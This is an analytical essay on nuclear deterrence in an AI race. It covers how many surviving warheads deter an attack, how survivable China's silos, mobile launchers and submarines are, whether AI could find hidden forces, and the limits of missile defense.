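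For those who favor MAIM, Delaney suggests putting data centers in remote places, away from military bases and critical civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. But making an attack less dangerous also makes it more tempting. For those who would rather see the United States race ahead, he suggests hardening the facilities and promising severe retaliation. This makes an attack less likely, but if deterrence failed, the United States would have to choose between breaking its promise and risking its cities.

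## How much surviving retaliation is enough to deter

A state deciding whether to attack a nuclear power will want to know how many of its own cities it could lose. The deterrence argument holds only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive to do the attacker "unacceptable" harm. Strategists' estimates of how many warheads that takes range from one to several hundred.

The exact number of warheads that must survive to deter an attack hardly matters for the United States, because a single American submarine that escaped could deliver 80 or more, which almost anyone would consider unacceptable. The number matters much more for China, which has fewer warheads and keeps nearly all of them in storage.

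### From one city to a fifth of the population

In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, gave the lowest answer. He wrote that any real political leader would know in advance that bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities would be a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". He thought analysts who treated the loss of dozens of cities as a real choice were living in an unreal world.

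Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense in the same administrations, used a far higher figure. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack. His analysts calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads.

Two of them, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later published the calculation in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They estimated that 100 warheads would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200 warheads the figures rose to 21 and 72 percent, and with 400 to 30 and 76 percent. Each warhead beyond 200 added little because the largest targets would already have been destroyed. McNamara based his standard mostly on these diminishing returns. Glaser and Fetter (2016) point out in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* that the standard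 was not an estimate of what Soviet leaders would tolerate.

The calculation also counted mainly blast damage and left out the fires that large nuclear weapons start. In later studies that included fire, far fewer warheads caused the same damage.

| Standard | Harm | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bundy, 1969 | One city destroyed | 1 |
| Glaser and Fetter, lower threshold | Ten US cities hit | 10 of medium yield |
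| Glaser and Fetter, upper threshold | About 20% of the US population killed | 40 of one megaton |
| McNamara's standard, with fire | 20% of the Soviet population killed | 70 of one megaton |
| McNamara's standard, mainly blast | 20–25% of the Soviet population killed, half of industry destroyed | 200 of one megaton |

Glaser and Fetter calculate that even ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centers of the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce more than a third of the country's output.

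### Deterring a war and surviving one

Bundy and McNamara were partly answering different questions. The prospect of losing one city may be enough to stop a leader from starting a war. But a leader who thinks nuclear war is coming anyway, as in the crises that worry Fearon, would want to save half the population even if dozens of cities were lost. Reducing the harm in this way is called damage limitation.

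Glaser and Fetter give an example of how easily officials confuse the two. In the late 1960s Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, wrote that if the United States could cut its own deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, the Soviets would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter think he was probably wrong, because it is hard to name anything a president would risk 10 million American deaths to do, but not 120 million.

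A state planning a war over AI would be making that choice in peacetime, so the low thresholds apply. The higher thresholds apply if a limited attack has already led to a crisis and one side thinks nuclear war is coming anyway.

Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States should not seek a damage-limitation capability against China. They expected China's mobile missiles to erode it, and thought that American and allied conventional forces could stop a Chinese attack in East Asia without it. Trying to preserve it would also be expensive and give both sides reasons to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. *Two Myths about Counterforce*, in War on the Rocks, takes the same position, arguing that Chinese and Russian forces will remain too survivable for a first strike to limit damage meaningfully.

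Green and Long replied that in a long arms race the United States could do much better against mobile missiles than Glaser and Fetter thought, and that this capability would be vital to American strategy. Much of the disagreement is about allies. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* explains that an American threat to use nuclear weapons first to defend Seoul or Berlin is credible only if the strike looks likely to disarm the enemy, because otherwise the United States would be sacrificing one of its own cities to protect an ally's.

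Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University also opposed the article in an exchange of letters (Kroenig, Glaser and Fetter 2017). In his book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), he argues that nuclear superiority helps even a state that cannot disarm its rival, because the superior state would suffer less in a nuclear war and so can run more risk in a crisis. To illustrate this with the auction model, suppose both sides value the prize at 100, and nuclear war would harm China by 1,000 but the United States by only 400. China will then accept a risk of war of up to 9 percent, and the United States up to 20 percent.

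Glaser and Fetter would reply that superiority adds little to a threat when the remaining damage still far exceeds the interests at stake. In this example, the United States would lose four times what it stood to gain. Kroenig defends his view with data on past crises, but even if he is right, superiority gives a state bargaining power. That might tempt a leading state to press China harder over AI, but it is a much weaker reason to order a disarming strike, which would make war certain.

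### China's decades with a small force

For several decades after its first nuclear test in 1964, China had only what Logan's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) calls a small and rudimentary force of immobile, highly vulnerable missiles. Most Chinese authors have not regarded this as a serious failing. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), they argue that a "medium" nuclear power does not need to match the United States so long as each side is vulnerable to the other.

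*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) examines when anyone began to believe that China could retaliate. Nobody believed it in the late 1960s, when China had some slow bombers and a few missiles that depended on fixed launch facilities. In August 1971, Henry Kissinger said that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974, US intelligence credited China with a "modest but credible" ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union.

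The main change was a new missile, the DF-3. China had only about 25 of them. They used liquid fuel, took four hours to prepare for launch and needed a convoy of service trucks, but they were mobile and China hid them. American analysts, and apparently Soviet ones, thought this was enough to deter an attack.

China's own leaders did not think it was enough, because they knew that very few missile regiments could launch without help from outside technicians. They became confident only around 1984, when the missile force went on combat duty. Wu attributes the ten-year gap to worst-case thinking. Foreign analysts knew that the missiles existed but not how badly the regiments worked, so they assumed that the missiles were ready.

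Up to a point, this history supports Bundy more than McNamara. It is good evidence of what it took to convince rivals that China could retaliate, but weaker evidence of what would have stopped a rival that strongly wanted to attack, because after 1974 perhaps neither superpower did. China also benefited from its rivals' ignorance, which better intelligence would reduce. If AI had let American analysts read the regiments' training reports, the analysts might have remained as doubtful of China's ability to retaliate as Chinese leaders were.

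### How many Chinese warheads would survive

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) later used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much of China's nuclear force would have survived a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation had always been "far from assured". Since China had accepted this for decades, he concluded that its own standard for effective deterrence must be very low.

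In the model, China moves its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites in a crisis, and the attacker has several chances to find them. The result therefore depends heavily on whether China has warning and on the probability of detection at each step, which outsiders have to estimate.

*Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), applies the model to China's 2025 force and to a larger force it might have in 2035. By its estimate, none of China's present silos would survive. Even if China fills its new silo fields with armed missiles, only two or three silos would be left.

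A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If an American submarine warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and warheads fail independently, two aimed at the same silo would both fail 1 percent of the time. Attacking China's roughly 320 newer silos this way would leave about three intact.

CSIS gives China's submarines little weight. They are much noisier than American and Russian ones, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. China would therefore retaliate mainly with its mobile missiles. Few would survive an attack in peacetime. If China's forces were on high alert in the 2030s and American surveillance had kept improving, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

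Whether 30 warheads are enough to deter depends on the standard. At 425 kilotons each, they would do about as much blast damage as 17 one-megaton warheads, because blast damage grows more slowly than yield (roughly with its two-thirds power). This is well above Glaser and Fetter's ten-city threshold but less than half of their upper threshold. By Bundy's standard, retaliation on this scale would be a disaster beyond history, even though the attack had destroyed nearly all of China's arsenal.

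A surprise attack in peacetime is more worrying because it might leave China with almost nothing to retaliate with. China's alert level therefore seems to matter more than the size of its stockpile. But raising the alert level means giving armed missiles to the military, and Kristensen and colleagues think Xi Jinping is unlikely to do this in normal times, having purged leaders of the missile force. As long as the warheads stay in a few storage sites, building more of them does little to help them survive.

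### What China's buildup changes

The new silos do increase the number of warheads an attack would require. A Pentagon draft described by WHMI, a local American news outlet, estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into them. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, and if it held back half of them to deter Russia, it would have 885 to use against China. Aiming two at each of 320 silos would take 640 and leave 245 for all other targets. Aiming three at each would reduce the expected number of surviving silos from three to about 0.3, but would take 960 warheads, more than the 885 available.

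CSIS makes a similar point and adds that American conventional cruise missiles could not easily make up the difference because many of the silos are too far inland. The United States could raise this limit by loading warheads it has in storage onto its missiles.

The estimates also assume that China does not fire before the American warheads land. If China could launch on warning, its silos would go from the most vulnerable part of its force to perhaps the most threatening. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that new American weapons might push China either to enlarge its force or to adopt launch on warning, and it now appears to be doing both.

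According to Logan, launch on warning would require China to have satellites and radars and to keep its forces on continuous alert. Its leaders would also have to delegate the launch decision in advance or exclude some leaders from it. This would be a large change for a leadership that has always insisted on tight political control. China had three early-warning satellites in orbit at the time of the CSIS analysis.

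### Why the average number of survivors misleads

Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, and the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others. On average, six warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^600, or about 0.24 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to reduce the chance of missing each warhead to about 1 in 5,700.

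An attacker is more likely to succeed when there are fewer targets. If it has a 95 percent chance of sinking each of six submarines, the number China has, its chance of sinking all six is about 74 percent. If it must also destroy 100 mobile launchers, with a 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying every target falls to about 27 percent. On average only 1.3 of the 106 targets would survive, but if success means losing no cities, the attack would probably fail.

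These calculations assume the failures are independent, which they would not be. Suppose there is a 94 percent chance that the attacker understands China's arsenal correctly and destroys all 600 warheads, and a 6 percent chance that one mistaken assumption leaves 100 of them untouched. Six still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is 94 percent instead of 0.24 percent, so assuming independence would greatly overstate China's security.

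A single cause can also destroy many weapons at once. For example, a hit on a storage site destroys every warhead there.

The extreme case is an attack on the leaders who would have to order retaliation. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit and could arrive with little warning. An adversary that used them to kill the president and most potential successors might reasonably expect to prevent or delay American retaliation, even with much of the arsenal intact. The paper suggests preparing a successor who could credibly survive and give the order.

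Shared causes are also a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon. Suppose the submarines, mobile launchers and silos each have a 10 percent chance of surviving because of a separate mistake by the attacker. The chance that at least one kind survives is then 27 percent. Adding more launchers would not help if the attacker already knew how to find them all.

### What the attacker has to believe

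No leader would know the true probabilities before attacking. The political scientist Devin Hagerty used the term "first-strike uncertainty" for an attacker's doubt about whether it can destroy all of its victim's nuclear weapons before they are used. He thought a little doubt was enough to deter. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough. Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, said that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, though it took a 95 percent chance to reassure the Europeans.

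Wu thinks this is too optimistic as a general rule, and that Lieber and Press made the opposite mistake by assuming near-perfect American intelligence. Some doubt always exists, so the useful question is how much doubt is enough to deter. He doesn't expect anyone to find an exact figure.

Doubt about the plan's assumptions is harder to remove than doubt about the weapons. Suppose military planners tell a president that an attack has a 95 percent chance of complete success. The president thinks the planners' picture of China's forces is 70 percent likely to be right, and that the attack would have only a 10 percent chance of complete success if the picture is wrong. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70 percent. Perfect weapons would raise this only to 73 percent. If the president became 95 percent sure of the picture, the overall chance would rise to about 91 percent with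 the same weapons.

AI would therefore do most to weaken first-strike uncertainty if it gave leaders intelligence that they trusted, whether or not it deserved their trust.

### Whether AI dominance would be worth a city

The French strategist Pierre Gallois argued in the 1960s that a medium-sized country could deter a superpower if it could do more harm than its own conquest was worth. On this reasoning, the number of warheads a country needs depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and permanent dominance through AGI would be a far larger gain than the conquest of France. For Pimpale, the feasibility of a first strike depends partly on the attacker's willingness to lose "a city or two". He thinks authoritarian governments and states already at war may be more willing than others.

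An invented example shows how the stakes could matter. Suppose one surviving warhead would do harm of 95, ten would do 632 and thirty would do 950, with the total approaching but never reaching 1,000 as the remaining targets become less important. (The formula is 1,000 × (1 − e^(−*k*/10)) for *k* warheads.)

| Value of the prize | Warheads needed if retaliation is certain | Warheads needed if retaliation has a 50% chance |
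|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 400 | 6 | 17 |
| 900 | 24 | No number is enough |
| 1,000 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

For ordinary stakes, Bundy's answer looks about right. As the attacker's expected gain grows, the number of retaliatory warheads needed to deter an attack rises slowly at first and then without limit. No arsenal could deter a leader who valued AI dominance as highly as the country's survival. If the leader doubted that retaliation would come, the same would be true at a somewhat lower value.

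Few leaders would probably reach that point, for two reasons. First, a state that is far ahead in AI can expect to gain much of the prize without a nuclear war, so the benefit of a disarming strike is only what it would add to those gains. Second, the lagging state, which has the most to fear from the race, would face the larger American arsenal. If China attacked to avoid subjugation, it would have to accept losing far more than a city or two.

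The historical evidence is thin. In 1983 McNamara recalled that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads during the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet Union about 300. He wrote that the prospect of tens of Soviet weapons surviving had nevertheless deterred him and Kennedy from even considering a nuclear attack. This fits Bundy's view, in a crisis where the stakes were high. But McNamara was writing two decades later, in an essay that argued against relying on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy had other ways to get the missiles out of Cuba.

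Fidel Castro is the main counterexample. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, he urged Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba, although he expected his own country to be destroyed. Castro thought his revolution was about to end, and a lagging state might see its rival's AGI as a similar threat. Khrushchev, who controlled the weapons, refused. The Soviet Union's survival did not depend on Cuba, so his refusal is weak evidence of what he would have done if it had.

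Countries have also endured enormous losses in war. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the Second World War, more than a nuclear attack on several cities might kill. But Soviet leaders did not choose those losses in advance, and once Germany had invaded, surrender was hardly safer.

Crisis exercises could provide better evidence. Researchers could give former officials the same scenario while varying the number of warheads expected to survive and the advantage that AGI would bring. If the officials refused to strike when ten warheads were expected to survive, however large the advantage, Bundy's standard would look fairly robust. If their answers changed with the size of the advantage, deterrence would depend on how convinced leaders were that AGI would bring permanent dominance. Participants would still know that no real city was at risk, so their refusals would be less informative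 than a willingness to accept losses that the designers had considered unthinkable.

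## Whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles

In the CSIS estimates, most of the Chinese warheads that survive do so because the attacker cannot find the trucks that carry them. American retaliation similarly depends on submarines staying hidden. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND were among the first to worry that AI could change this. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), they warned that by 2040 AI might help a state find and target its rival's hidden forces, and that rivals might act on that fear whether or not it was justified.

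AI could help search the data from satellites and other sensors, which probably already collect more than human analysts can examine. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a government could train software to recognize missile trucks using pictures of them, including some from parades in Beijing. Software might also combine faint sonar, radar and magnetic signals that would mean little separately, or run large numbers of underwater drones. But AI can only work with what the sensors detect, and they detect very little from submarines.

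### How sound travels under water

Sound travels faster in warm water and under high pressure. It slows down as the water cools below the surface, then speeds up again deeper down as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slower water in between, which traps some of them in a layer called the deep sound channel. There they can travel hundreds of miles with little loss, so microphones in the right place can pick up a noisy submarine from very far away. Shallow seas have no such channel, and how sound fades there varies with the season, the seabed and the direction it travels.

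Modern submarines are too quiet for AI to help much in finding them. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution describes a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage between Japanese islands. The study estimated that an American listening array on the seabed could detect a slow-moving Chinese submarine at between 5 and 63 kilometers, and an array towed behind a ship at only 1 to 6 kilometers. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

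Anyone listening for submarines also has to trade off missed submarines against false alarms. Suppose a sonar network makes a million checks a day, and a submarine is present in ten of them. If the network's software catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in one check in a thousand, the navy receives nine real contacts and about 1,000 false ones. If AI cut the false alarms a hundredfold, there would be about ten, and aircraft could investigate every contact.

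The most realistic way for AI to help find submarines is probably to improve passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. A submarine's owner can also make detection harder by creating more false alarms, for example with a decoy that plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia appears to be developing a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 kilometers.

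### What satellites could detect

Radar cannot penetrate seawater, so a radar satellite would have to look for the disturbance a submarine makes at the surface. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that a fast, shallow submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimeters. A satellite might detect these, but only if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 meters makes no detectable waves, and missile submarines on patrol have little reason to go faster or shallower.

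Laser light penetrates some way into the sea. Chinese scientists caused alarm when they proposed a research satellite with a laser that would be a step towards a "transparent ocean" in the upper layers. But lasers are blocked by clouds, which cover between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Water also scatters the light, and Stefanick notes that any object about 10 meters across would look like a submarine. He does not consider such satellites an immediate threat.

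A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and a sensor can detect the distortion from about 1 kilometer away. Some people claim that quantum sensors could extend this range to 6 kilometers. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so that would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Decoys could also fool such a sensor more easily.

Combining many weak readings helps, up to a point. If 100 sensors pick up the same signal and their noise is independent, averaging their readings makes the signal ten times stronger relative to the noise. But if the signal in each is a thousand times weaker than the noise, it takes a million sensors to make the two equal. Better software can get closer to this limit but cannot exceed it.

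### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Experts have been wrong about submarines before. During the Cold War, most civilian analysts thought that nobody could track a fleet of missile submarines. Evidence in Austin Long and Brendan Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) suggests that the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines well for long periods.

Geography helped the United States track Soviet submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to enter the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The submarines were also noisy, and a network of American seabed microphones detected and roughly located them through the deep sound channel. Quiet attack submarines and aircraft then closed in. Sometimes an American submarine followed a Soviet one for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three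 such pursuits ended in a collision.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines with missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. It kept them in "bastions", seas that its ships and aircraft could protect and that were too shallow for the deep sound channel. The United States responded with more sensitive towed sonar, attack submarines that waited outside Soviet ports and, reportedly, taps on Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were.

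A commander's recollection is not proof, and Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. But the history shows how limited outsiders' knowledge can be. The Soviet fleet was vulnerable while most published analysis described such fleets as safe, and the details of how American codebreakers helped are still secret. Better sensors were only part of the reason the fleet was vulnerable, since the American navy also had noisy targets, a narrow passage to watch and stolen information about Soviet patrols.

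### American, Russian and Chinese submarines today

American missile submarines have none of the weaknesses that exposed the Soviet ones. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they sail directly into tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean. Russia and China keep their missile submarines closer to home because the submarines are easier to detect and have to pass American allies to reach the open sea. Russia's newest ones may be nearly as quiet as American ones. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated China's missile submarines as noisier than Russian attack submarines of a Cold War design, but later Chinese versions seem to be quieter. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

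Even in the smaller Russian and Chinese patrol areas, a search would be slow. Stefanick imagines ten American submarines looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers. He favors the searchers by assuming that they detect anything within 10 kilometers, never have a false alarm, face no interference, and know which fifth of the area each target is in. Moving at 10 kilometers per hour, they would need 63 days to cover the area once. If the targets also move, they would need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding each one.

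If AI doubled the detection range, the search would take half as long. To shorten it from 180 days to one, the United States would need 180 times the range or 1,800 submarines. Finding American submarines would be even harder, since they are quieter and patrol an area at least ten times as large.

Underwater drones could in theory replace the 1,800 submarines. But a drone's batteries or fuel run out long before a missile submarine's patrol ends, so each drone would have to hand over the chase to another. In one Chinese analysis, a large drone with an advanced power source could travel at 9 kilometers per hour for about 12 days, covering 2,780 kilometers. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometers, which he considers optimistic. Covering 10 million square kilometers at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or under repair.

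He calls this impractical, but that depends partly on the price of the drones. If AI made them as cheap as Pimpale expects weapons to become, and each cost $1 million, the 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion, which a superpower could afford. The drones would still have trouble signaling to each other, because the submarine could probably hear any signal loud enough to reach the next drone 10 kilometers away.

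Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain a reliable second-strike force for the next 20 years and beyond. He expects new sensors and drones to help the defender first, because they are much easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than in distant seas. China is already building such a system, the Transparent Ocean Initiative, which Small Wars Journal describes as a network from the seabed to space that monitors the South China Sea. The network could endanger American attack submarines hunting Chinese missile submarines there, but not American missile submarines in the middle of the Pacific.

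Other forecasters disagree. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2020) describes an Australian study that looked 30 years ahead and judged that missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, argued in 2025 that submarines will no longer move unseen, and Asia Times reports that he thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. The Asia Times article also mentions Chinese claims that a new AI system could reduce a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute replied that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound.

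The Strategist points out that similar predictions in the 1970s and 1980s did not come true for American submarines, partly because the technologies that caused the alarm also led to effective countermeasures. The sea may also be getting harder to search. Shipping is making it noisier, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of sonar in most of the areas it studied.

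Stefanick and Sanchez have the stronger case on American submarines, because they name specific physical limits, and a general expectation of progress is no reason to think those limits will be overcome. But the 20-year forecast is based on technology advancing at its usual pace. If AGI compressed decades of research into a few years, it might overcome the limits set by batteries and cost, though not those set by noise and distance.

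### Why the hunt for Iraqi missiles is a poor guide

The best-known attempt to find truck-mounted missiles failed, even though they can't hide underwater as submarines do. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single one.

Long and Green think people draw the wrong lesson from the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States had not studied where the launchers hid before the war. Iraqi crews took their orders by landline or courier, which left few radio messages to intercept. A government would probably want faster contact with its nuclear missiles. A Scud launcher also weighs less than half as much as a mobile intercontinental missile, which can use only certain roads. The pilots hunting the Scuds had orders to avoid great risks, and they carried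 conventional bombs. An attacker with nuclear weapons would not need to know a launcher's position so precisely.

Since 1991 the United States has developed stealthy drones that can watch an area for hours, small ground sensors that detect passing vehicles, and systems that quickly locate the source of a radio signal. These would probably work better against North Korea than against China, which has strong air defenses and much more territory. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concludes that the United States and others are becoming more able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

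During the Cold War, the United States aimed for less than a disarming strike requires. In 1985 Ronald Reagan ordered urgent work on attacking the Soviet Union's new mobile missiles. According to a declassified official history, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of them. Meeting that goal would have limited the damage from Soviet retaliation, but up to half of the missiles could have survived.

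### Tracking trucks from space

Ordinary camera satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30 percent of the time. Continuous tracking therefore requires radar. One kind of radar produces detailed images and works best on stopped vehicles, while another detects movement. If coverage lapses for ten minutes, a truck traveling at 60 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where it was last seen, an area of about 300 square kilometers. After an hour, the area is about 11,000 square kilometers, though roads and terrain would rule out much of it.

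In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to build and about the same amount to run for 20 years. According to Fetter and Sankaran, under the most optimistic assumptions the system could have watched for fast-moving vehicles in a given place between 40 and 67 percent of the time. Enough satellites to take detailed images 75 percent of the time would have cost about $88 billion.

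Radar satellites have since become far cheaper, but the cost of covering ground at the same rate has fallen by at most about half. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, compared with about $1 billion for each additional satellite in the 2007 study. Each covers ground only about a hundredth as fast, though, so matching one large satellite would take about 100 small ones, costing $500 million to $1 billion. Many small satellites can also pass over the same place more often than one large one. In 2021 the US Space Force said it was developing satellites to track moving vehicles, a task it had until then left mostly to aircraft.

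Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek* (2021), is the most detailed public analysis of whether radar satellites could track mobile missiles. MacDonald simulated different groups of satellites, estimated how often they would detect missile launchers, and modeled attacks on a large and a smaller nuclear power. He found that tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The defender could undermine the system with countermeasures that are cheap or already available, so he thought it unlikely to threaten mobile missiles seriously.

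If AI cut the price of the satellites tenfold, to a few tens of billions, they would fit well within an American or Chinese defense budget. MacDonald's argument would then depend entirely on countermeasures such as nets and decoys. Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could also shoot down or disable some of the satellites during a crisis and move its launchers through the gaps. The attacker might take this as a sign that war was about to begin.

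### Whether deception makes the problem unsolvable

Geist has become more skeptical since his paper with Lohn. In his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that combining data from many sensors is computationally intractable when the enemy uses deception. In his view, the number of possible interpretations grows so fast that even an extremely powerful computer could not work through them.

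Suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks twice, an hour apart. There are 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the first picture to those in the second. With a third picture, there are 13 trillion. A computer can quickly find the best match between two pictures without trying them all. For three or more, the general problem is "NP-hard", which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

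However, NP-hardness describes the worst case. Planning the shortest route for a delivery van is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies use software every day that finds good routes without proving that they are the best. Air-defense systems track many aircraft at once in a similar way. An attacker may not even need to solve the matching problem, because it only has to know where the ten trucks are now, not which truck is which.

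Finding missile trucks differs from planning delivery routes in two ways. A delivery company has no opponent trying to make its problem harder. The consequences of a small error also differ, since a route that is 2 percent too long wastes a little fuel, while missing 2 percent of the launchers could lead to the destruction of several cities. A good approximation might therefore be enough for damage limitation but not for a disarming strike.

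Missing information supports Geist's conclusion better than slow computation does. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. Similarly, more computing cannot distinguish a missile launcher from a truck if the two look identical to every sensor. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary freight truck. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 300,000 trucks. If the launchers look distinctive and the software wrongly flags one truck in a thousand, it will produce 300 false targets, and an attacker with enough warheads might strike them all. If the launchers are disguised and the software wrongly flags one truck in ten, it will produce 30,000 false targets.

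Such a perfect disguise is difficult. The Soviet design needed a missile light enough for an ordinary truck, whereas the launcher for China's DF-31A weighs roughly 100 tons. A real launcher also gives off heat, sends radio messages, travels with support vehicles and returns to a military base. AI is good at finding the one detail that a disguise fails to hide. But Fetter and Sankaran point out that a country may not practice all its countermeasures in peacetime. The attacker would then be using its software against some of them for the first time on the day of the attack, with no chance to retrain it after mistakes.

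Computational complexity does not rule out AI that can find most mobile missiles most of the time, but deception can still prevent an attacker from knowing that it has found them all.

### Which forces are most exposed

China's mobile launchers are the most exposed of the forces considered here. In peacetime an attacker would not need AI to find them, because they normally sit in known garrisons with their warheads stored elsewhere. AI tracking would matter only after the launchers dispersed. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI could still find most of them, but grants that a defender could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

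Better satellites would add to the danger that Lieber and Press saw in dispersing missile launchers during a crisis, because an attacker could watch the preparations and strike before the launchers left. China could avoid this by keeping some armed launchers moving at all times, if its leaders were willing to give the military that much control.

Chinese submarines are probably the next most exposed, although a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the navy to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis. Russian submarines are harder to find, and American ones are the hardest.

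American submarines will probably remain hard to find at least into the 2030s, mainly because of the size of the ocean and how sound and light behave in it. Whether China's mobile launchers can stay hidden is much less certain. That depends on which radio messages intelligence agencies can read, which decoys China has built and how well its crews follow their procedures, all of which governments keep secret. AI could expose the launchers by helping an agency break codes or steal patrol schedules, and public studies of satellites cannot rule that out.

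## Whether AI can make missile defense work against a large arsenal

An attacker that failed to destroy one submarine or a few missile trucks would have to shoot down the missiles they launched. No country can do that reliably today. For a disarming first strike to succeed, AI would probably have to make missile defense far better or far cheaper.

### The three phases of a missile's flight

The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides a long-range missile's flight into three phases. In the first, the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. Their plume is easy to see, and a single hit can stop all of the missile's warheads before they separate. But an interceptor has to start close enough to reach the missile in time, usually from near the enemy's territory or from orbit.

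In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender time for more than one attempt to intercept them, but in a vacuum a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many metal-coated balloons and hide a warhead inside one of them, so they all look alike. The defender then has to shoot at every balloon that might contain a warhead.

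In the terminal phase, air resistance slows the decoy balloons and exposes the warhead. This phase lasts less than a minute, so the defender needs interceptors near every possible target, and the attacker can target a city that has none.

The attacker also chooses the time, the direction and the number of missiles, and it can blind the defender's radars. A one-megaton nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers creates a region of ionized gas more than 400 kilometers wide. The radars that track warheads for the American system could not detect objects in or behind it.

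### The American system and its tests

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its mainland against long-range missiles, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" designed to ram the warhead in midcourse. The system is meant to stop a small attack by a country like North Korea.

The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. The tests were easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and in every successful test the target was brightly sunlit against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once.

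The American Physical Society expects operators to fire four or five interceptors at each object they cannot rule out as a warhead, so the system's 44 interceptors would be enough for about ten objects. Judging by SIPRI's figures, a Chinese missile submarine carries about 12 warheads, so one submarine could exhaust the system without using decoys.

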